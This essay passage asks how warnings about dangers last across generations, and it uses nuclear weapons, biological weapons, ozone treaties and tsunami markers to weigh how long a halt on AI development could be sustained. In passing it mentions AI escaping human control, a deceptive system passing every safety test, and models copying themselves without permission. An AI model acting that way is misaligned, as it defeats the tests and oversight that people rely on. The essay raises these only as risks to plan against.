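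Experience may change what people worry about more than how much they worry. Among the users Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 51% had felt lazy at least some of the time when using a chatbot, 39% felt they were growing too dependent on it, and 22% had felt manipulated. Most also said it had helped them, such as by teaching them something new. People who have never used a chatbot are less likely to know about these effects. But using one to write an email teaches people very little about whether a far more capable system could escape human control.

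### When a new condition seems normal

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a different effect of familiarity, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal.

Suppose that a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year and a scientist's career lasts 35 years. Each scientist sees about half of the fish disappear. After three careers, only 12% of the original stock is left, but nobody has seen a loss of more than about half. For this reason, Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes seriously. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets. He was fishing between Denmark and Sweden, in waters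 that later had no bluefin tuna.

A 2005 study of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California supported the idea. Old fishers named about five times as many depleted species as young fishers did. The young had fished the same waters, but most of the losses had happened before they started fishing.

Shifting baselines matter most for gradual AI risk, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. A manager who starts work in 2026 may be uneasy about letting software choose whom to fire. Her successor in 2046 may find this normal and worry only when software chooses who runs the company. Neither sees a change dramatic enough to prompt an objection.

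People are sometimes right to treat a new condition as normal. Those who grew up with lifts that had no attendant, for example, were right not to fear them. But people can't judge whether a danger is still real from their sense of what is normal. They need records from before their time, such as how often people used to overrule software and how often they were right to do so.

The young people in Gallup's survey can't yet show whether baselines are shifting, because even the youngest were about ten when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. People born in 2020 will have no memory of life without chatbots. When they turn 18 in 2038, pollsters can compare them with people who remember life before chatbots.

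### What schools teach about AI

Rules about AI have spread quickly in American schools. Walsh (2026), in *Frustration, Skepticism*, reports from the same Gallup survey that nearly three-quarters of school students said their school had rules on using AI for schoolwork, up from 51% a year earlier, and that 65% could use it for assignments. Students learn from these rules when using AI counts as cheating, but they may not learn much about cloned voices, biological weapons or loss of control.

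Students have also formed their own opinions about AI. According to IT-Online's *Gen Z is more resentful of AI as adoption stagnates* (2026), 52% of school students expect to need AI skills in higher education, while 80% of all the young people surveyed thought that using AI to finish tasks faster would probably make learning harder. They could have picked up the view that AI makes learning harder from a teacher, a parent or from doing their own homework.

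There is much less evidence on whether schools teach the larger dangers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, plans to test 15-year-olds' media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international school assessment. That should show how well they can judge a chatbot's answers, which is a different skill from explaining why some scientists fear losing control of AI and others don't.

Ruth and Omar could easily agree that schools should teach about AI and then quarrel over the textbook. She would want a chapter on loss of control, and he would want one on biased hiring. An author who tried to please both might describe their testing law but leave out the reasons for it, so students would learn the rule without learning about the danger behind it.

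Schooling seems to affect which events people remember as important. In Schuman and Rodgers's 2000 survey, each step up a five-point education scale multiplied the odds of naming the Second World War or the Great Depression by about 1.5, but people at every level of education were equally likely to name the Kennedy assassination. Better-educated people also differ from others in many other ways, so schooling may not be the whole cause. Schuman and Corning doubt that a lesson can have the emotional force of living through an event.

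A taught memory can become more vivid when something similar happens. When journalists were comparing the Great Recession with the Depression of the 1930s, the Americans most likely to name the Depression in surveys included both the oldest respondents, born between 1900 and 1910, and the youngest, born between 1981 and 1991. The youngest had no grandparent's memory of the Depression to draw on, but historians had recorded it and the news gave young people a reason to look at that record.

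## What has kept warnings alive for decades

People who never saw a danger can still avoid it if someone passes on the rule for avoiding it, the reason for the rule, or both. A villager who knows only that nobody builds below a certain line can't judge whether a new sea wall has made the low ground safe. If she also knows about the tsunami that killed her great-grandparents, she can ask how high the water came and compare that with the height of the wall.

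Societies pass on warnings in several ways, and each has a cost.

| Carrier | What it preserves | Who pays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | The rule, often with only a vague sense of the reason | Whoever gives up something useful | Someone breaks it and gains, or argues that a new case doesn't count |
| Treaty | The rule, with a short statement of the reason | Governments and the industries they restrict | It expires, or a party leaves or cheats |
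| Inspecting body | The rule, and evidence of who obeys it | Taxpayers and the organisations under inspection | Inspectors lose access, miss hidden sites, or keep checking for an outdated danger |
| Profession | Both, through training | Members and their clients | Employers reward silence, and outsiders never learn the reason |
| Ritual | The memory of a loss, more than the rule | People who give their time | They repeat the words without thinking about them |
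| Physical marker | Both, if people can read it | Its builders, then whoever repairs it | People ignore it, misread it or need the land |

Nuclear weapons have had all six, and nobody has used one in war since August 1945.

### The nuclear taboo

In the 1950s, many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Tannenwald (2005) argues that a taboo developed instead, meaning a shared belief that nobody may use nuclear weapons first, not just the fact that nobody has used them since 1945.

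Some people in those years thought that nuclear weapons were like any others, and that using them was right or wrong depending on the target. Others thought that any use was wrong. By Tannenwald's account, the second view prevailed because campaigners, the United Nations and countries without the bomb kept pressing it, against the wishes of the United States government, which wanted to be free to use the bomb in its own defence. The military stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only from the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed.

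The Korean War is one of Tannenwald's main cases. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) recounts that many in President Eisenhower's administration thought atomic weapons could halt China's counteroffensive. By their account, Tannenwald believes Eisenhower held back because of how people at home and abroad would react. China had no bomb, so fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation can't explain his restraint. But China's Soviet ally did have one, and Eisenhower may also have feared setting a precedent. Eighty years without nuclear war could have come from either moral revulsion or fear, so the record alone can't show how strong the nuclear taboo is.

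Other rules of war have collapsed quickly. When the Second World War began, President Roosevelt asked both sides not to bomb civilians from the air, but by 1945 American aircraft were burning Japanese cities. *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (Gibbons and Lieber, 2018) compares that rule with the one against using nuclear weapons and concludes that the nuclear rule is much more fragile than most analysts think. However, the rule against bombing cities had far less time to take hold, which weakens the comparison.

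Tannenwald says that people now follow the nuclear taboo without thinking. This makes it easy to maintain, but people who have never thought about a rule may struggle to defend it when someone proposes an exception. Several countries are developing more accurate nuclear weapons with smaller explosions. People who believe all nuclear weapons are wrong will reject these, but those who object only because nuclear weapons kill civilians may accept one that is expected to kill fewer. Goddard and Larkin therefore think the future of the taboo depends partly on how leaders argue about it.

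### An invented war with Iran

Ordinary polls suggest that Americans have turned against the bomb. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) compares answers given 70 years apart to a question about what the United States should have done to Japan.

| Answer | 1945 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Use no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| First demonstrate one over an unpopulated area | 13.8% | 31.6% |
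| Drop both bombs on cities, as happened | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Quickly drop many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |

(The table leaves out people who gave another answer or none.)

People who answer such a question don't have to give anything up, so Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated the choice that President Truman was said to face in 1945. In July 2015 they showed a representative sample of Americans a fictional news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship, Congress had declared war, and more than 10,000 American troops had died. The president could order an invasion that would kill about 20,000 more, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender.

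Among participants who read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 56% preferred it to the invasion, compared with 67% of those who read about a conventional strike that would kill the same number. Fewer than half preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, but 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

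The two strikes that killed 100,000 people differed only in the type of weapon, so the 11-point gap between them is a rough measure of the taboo on the weapon itself. The gap should have been much larger if most people thought nuclear weapons were unusable. It is imprecise because each group was fairly small; Truthout's *Survey reveals public support for nuclear strikes* reports a total sample of 620.

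People also supported the strike for reasons other than saving soldiers. Another group could also choose a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader with a spiritual role but no political power. Although the deal would have avoided the invasion, 40.3% preferred the nuclear strike and 41.1% chose the deal. Most supporters of a strike said the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government.

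### What the critics found

Carpenter and Montgomery repeated part of the experiment in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and reached a more hopeful conclusion. When they asked some people an open question about what the United States should do, most rejected both the invasion and the attack on the city, and suggested negotiating, withdrawing or bombing military targets, UMass Amherst reports. More than 80% agreed that civilians should never be targeted. People who had to think about law and ethics first were much less likely to approve of the strike.

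Carpenter and Montgomery also worry that such surveys do harm. With Alexandria Nylen, they found that people who had just considered the Iran story were more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal. In *Breaking Bad?* (2020), the three add that telling people about earlier results can increase support for war crimes.

The two teams may both be right, because they measured different things. An open question shows what people would ask a president to do, while a forced choice shows what they would accept if he told them there were only two options. A president who wanted to use the bomb would probably tell them that. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) make a similar distinction in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*. They think ordinary surveys capture considered opinions, while scenarios capture emotional reactions.

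Neither result shows what a president would do. Goddard and Larkin cite research on Cold War wargames in which officials worried about retaliation and about gaining a reputation as warmongers. The taboo might hold among officials even if the public would abandon it in a crisis, or a frightened public might push an unwilling president to break it. For AI, a poll in which most people support a halt is weak evidence of how they would answer during a war if the government told them that a forbidden model could save 20,000 soldiers.

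### What each generation remembers

The people who saw what an atomic bomb does are dying. The number of living survivors in Japan fell below 100,000 in 2025, and their average age is over 86, Swissinfo reports. Half of the 1,200 Japanese people surveyed that year had heard first-hand accounts of the war, but fewer than half of the teenagers had.

The loss of witnesses hasn't made young people approve of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a June 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views on whether use of atomic* (2025), 27% of Americans under 30 called the bombings justified and 44% called them unjustified. Among those aged 65 and over, 48% called them justified. Young Americans are also less convinced that nuclear weapons keep the peace. In a survey cited by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, 15% of Generation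 Z and 31% of baby boomers thought American nuclear weapons had been "very effective" at preventing wars.

But YouGov found in March 2024 that 23% of Americans under 40 considered it acceptable for a country to use nuclear weapons first, compared with 11% of older people. Sagan and Valentino had found the opposite pattern, with older people more willing to bomb Iran. The YouGov result may be unreliable because its panel consists of volunteers, and some young people in such panels answer carelessly. Pew once found that 12% of under-30s in a volunteer survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

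Remembering a war can also make people want nuclear weapons more. CSIS's *Why Young South Koreans Are Cooling on the Bomb* explains that South Koreans who lived through the Korean War and its aftermath are keener than the young for their country to have its own. They remember an invasion and don't want to depend on the United States to stop another. Someone who lives through a disaster caused by AI might likewise conclude that her country needs stronger AI to defend itself.

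### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

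Russia says it offered to keep the limits for another year and got no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China, which is reluctant. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) attributes this reluctance partly to China's smaller arsenal. France plans to increase its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

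On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated a statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but accepted no limits. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the language modest but welcome.

Some more modest arrangements from the Cold War still work. The United States and Russia notify each other before they launch certain missiles, and each keeps a communication centre open day and night. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to assure Russia that their forces were not preparing to attack it. These arrangements may have lasted longer than the limits on weapons because both sides constantly benefit from them and neither has to give up a weapon.

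The nuclear taboo has outlasted New START so far, but a few months is too short to show that it can last without treaties. Tannenwald is now less confident about the wider set of nuclear rules and habits, which she describes in *The Great Unraveling* as in decline.

### Two treaties, with and without a way to check

Governments agreed in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention never to develop or stockpile germ weapons, but set up no body to carry out inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

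Soviet leaders lied about their biological weapons programme, so they evidently knew that other countries took the rule against such weapons seriously. But thousands of Soviet biologists went on making them. Their profession didn't stop them, partly because the state employed them and kept their work secret, and some believed that the Americans were cheating too. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention is cheap to run, with only a handful of permanent staff, but its members still can't check whether anyone is breaking it.

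The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The treaty at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but its members have since tightened it repeatedly.

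Several features helped the Montreal Protocol last. Panels of experts review the evidence at least every four years, so new officials keep hearing the reason for the rule. Members can speed up cuts to chemicals already on the list without ratifying a new treaty. Companies found substitutes, so people could still buy refrigerators, and rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

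AI has no equivalent of these substitutes, because people want the most capable models for their capability. Scientists also can't find a secret training run by sampling the air. They would need records of chips, electricity and data centres, and the owners could hide some of them. An AI treaty could copy the regular reviews and the fund more easily.

### Stones, rings and spikes

A stone on a hillside above the Japanese hamlet of Aneyoshi marks the height below which nobody should build. Residents put it up after a tsunami in 1933. Its inscription explains that the sea had destroyed the hamlet in 1896 and again that year, leaving two survivors the first time and four the second. An unusually large tsunami in March 2011 stopped about 100 metres short of the stone, and every house survived.

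This warning lasted 78 years, much longer than the villagers along the Vltava stayed cautious. But Aneyoshi became famous because its stone worked. Hundreds of similar stones stand along that coast, and in many places people built below them. Aneyoshi had only about a dozen households and enough land uphill, while a growing port would have lost a lot by obeying. The rule also covered only houses, and a mother from the hamlet and her three children died in 2011 when the wave caught their car on low ground elsewhere.

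In 1993 Sandia National Laboratories published a study of a much harder problem: how to warn people away from buried nuclear waste for 10,000 years, about twice as long as writing has existed. The New Mexico site holds waste from nuclear weapons in a bed of salt about 650 metres down. Two teams, drawn from fields such as anthropology, linguistics, astronomy and materials science, worked separately on markers for it.

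One team sketched fields of enormous stone spikes and thorns to frighten people who couldn't read. The experts also proposed messages ranging from a simple sign that people had made the place to a detailed account of the nuclear waste buried there. The messages would be in several languages, with blank space for later readers to add their own. But a frightening monument can attract visitors, as the tombs of the pharaohs attracted robbers. The United States plans to finish the markers only after the site closes, so nobody knows whether they would work.

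In the early 1980s, the linguist Thomas Sebeok proposed that each generation rewrite the warning about nuclear waste for the next three, and suggested that an "atomic priesthood" could add rituals and legends to keep people away. Rewriting would keep the warning readable as language changes, but it depends on people who get nothing in return for the work. A legend might keep people away for centuries after everyone had forgotten about radiation, but then no one could tell when the site had become safe.

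Professions already combine ritual with training. Since 1925, Canadian engineers have received a plain ring at a private ceremony. Many people associate the ring with the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907 and killed 75 workers after its designers badly underestimated its weight. The ceremony reminds engineers that their mistakes can kill people, and they learn at university how to calculate a bridge's weight. AI engineers have no common degree, licence or ceremony, and many learned their trade at companies competing to build the next model.

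### Fears that last too long

Taboos, agencies and legends can keep a mistaken or exaggerated warning alive just as well as a sound one. Nuclear power is a disputed case. Even on fairly high estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl, nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, mainly because coal pollutes the air. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months. They never reopened, and the country closed its last reactor in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that replacing nuclear power largely with fossil fuels caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

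Opponents of nuclear power reply that new reactors are slow and expensive to build, that their waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, and that the technology can help a country make bombs. These reasons don't depend on an exaggerated fear of accidents. Germany had also passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so its decision after Fukushima mostly restored an earlier policy.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* uses American nuclear regulation to show how caution can go too far. Its author, Scott Alexander, exaggerates when he writes that the country has had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, because the commission stopped anyone from building a plant until 2023. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of plants that companies had ordered earlier opened after 1975. High costs and slow growth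 in electricity demand also discouraged new orders. His better point is that people blame a regulator for an accident, but hardly anyone notices the benefits they missed because of a delay.

Genetically modified crops have divided people in a similar way. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the approved crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones, but in 2024 a Philippine court stopped the growing of Golden Rice, which was modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, a cause of blindness in children. Critics point out that the rice also had years of technical problems. Many of them object less to eating such crops than to weedkiller use and companies owning seeds, which food safety studies don't address.

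A ban also makes a mistaken fear hard to correct, because people gain no experience of what is banned. As with the prevention paradox, when no disaster happens, it is hard to tell whether the ban prevented one or there was little danger to begin with.

### Could a halt to AI last too long?

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a moratorium on advanced AI could easily become indefinite. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions that have no fixed end and delay advanced AI by more than a decade.

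If companies must prove that a system is safe before building it, they may never succeed, because a deceptive system could pass every test. Chips and methods keep improving during the halt, so the jump in capability when it ends gets bigger, and ending it looks more dangerous every year. People who joined the coalition for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs, will also want to keep the halt. Eventually people may see a world without advanced AI as normal.

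Barnett thinks a halt to AI development would do great harm, because people would go without cures and wealth that AI might have brought, and other dangers would remain. He also believes only a world government with extensive surveillance could keep up a halt for more than a few decades, since any country that broke it could become enormously rich.

His historical examples are mixed. Biologists who paused some genetic experiments in 1974 soon resumed them under safety rules. He counts the 1958 halt to nuclear tests among those that became permanent, because a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere. But that halt collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. The treaty restored only part of it, since both countries could still test underground.

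Alexander finds the fear of a world dictatorship silly, because global treaties usually fail by being too weak. He expects voters to stop supporting a ban once it affects their laptops and games consoles. David Manheim, who wants a moratorium, also doubts that governments would keep a policy after everyone agreed it was unnecessary. His argument is less reassuring if people never agree, and the forecasters who argued for months agreed on almost nothing about extinction.

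### Could it collapse too soon?

The opposite worry is that a halt would become harder to enforce every year. Barnett himself notes that the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Suppose training a forbidden model costs $1 billion when the halt begins, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. In the last column, better methods also halve the computing needed every three years.

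| Years into the halt | Cheaper computing only | Cheaper computing and better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10 | $63 million | $6 million |
| 20 | $4 million | $38,000 |
| 30 | $240,000 | $240 |

Inspectors could watch the few organisations able to spend $1 billion, but they couldn't watch everyone with $240. These figures apply only if research continues during the halt. If governments also restricted chip factories and research into better methods, costs would fall more slowly, but far more people would have to obey the rules. Alexander guesses that even drastic limits on computing could only delay advanced AI from about 2040 to 2070.

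Public support for a halt could shrink while the cost of cheating falls. After 40 years, most voters would have been children or not yet born when the halt began. They would know about the danger only from other people's accounts, but they would feel the halt's harm directly if they or their parents had an illness that AI might have cured.

A halt could remain law for decades because nobody wanted responsibility for repealing it, while a few governments trained forbidden models in secret. It would then have stopped only the careful companies. Something like this happened with the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union publicly supported while violating it.

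### How AI differs from the bomb

In the debate Alexander describes, one side took the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that an AI pause was impossible. The other replied that more countries would have nuclear weapons if there had been no treaties. Both sides compared AI to nuclear weapons, but the comparison is poor in several ways.

The campaigners who built the nuclear taboo could show photographs of Hiroshima in ruins and introduce survivors. AI has caused no comparable disaster, so people who want to halt it are asking for a taboo before the one that would justify it.

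Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in what people would have to give up. Ordinary people have no use for nuclear weapons, so the taboo against using them takes away nothing they would notice. A halt to AI development might let people keep today's chatbots, and they rarely miss things that haven't been invented yet, such as new medicines. But if one country refused to stop, people elsewhere could see the benefits they were going without.

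It is also harder to say what an AI halt would forbid. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and Tannenwald thinks this clear line between using and not using the bomb helps make the taboo strong. A limit on training has to be a number, like the threshold in the House bill on state AI laws, and a number that officials revise every few years can hardly provoke the revulsion that a nuclear explosion does. Campaigners might do better to stigmatise something people can picture, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without permission.

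### Renewal dates, reviews and demonstrations

Some proposals are designed to keep a pause in AI development from lasting too long or ending too soon. Manheim suggested pausing only until governments had set up an agency that could approve small systems quickly and check the most capable ones for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or spreading copies of themselves. Another proposal, which Alexander calls a surgical pause, would begin just before AI became dangerous and last only as long as the leading developers stayed ahead. It would waste less time, but would require someone to recognise the right moment.

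A renewal date makes people reconsider the reasons for a halt, but much depends on what happens if they can't agree. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The United States and Russia used it in 2021, so the treaty's limits would end when it ran out unless they negotiated a new agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

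Suppose that legislators review an AI halt every five years. At each review, there is a 30% chance that a majority votes to keep the halt, a 20% chance that a majority votes to end it, and a 50% chance of deadlock. If deadlock ends the halt, it has a 30% chance of surviving each review and a 0.2% chance of surviving five in a row. If deadlock continues the halt, those chances rise to 80% and 33%. Ruth would want deadlock to continue the halt, and Omar would want it to end the halt. As a compromise, deadlock could extend the halt once, for two years, while a review body publishes new evidence.

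That body would need evidence that didn't depend on anyone's memory. The biologists of 1974 could end their pause because they met the following year and agreed on the safety precautions each kind of experiment needed. They later relaxed the rules as experiments turned out to be harmless. An AI halt that banned all research on capable models would prevent this kind of learning, so it should probably allow tests under strict containment.

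Public demonstrations could show each generation the danger, or its absence. From the late 1950s, scientists in St. Louis collected hundreds of thousands of children's baby teeth and found that the amount of radioactive strontium in them rose with atmospheric nuclear testing. Parents could understand this finding without knowing nuclear physics. For AI, a review body could repeat sealed tests of capable models every few years and publish the reassuring results as prominently as the alarming ones. Voters born after the halt began could then use recent evidence to judge whether to keep it.
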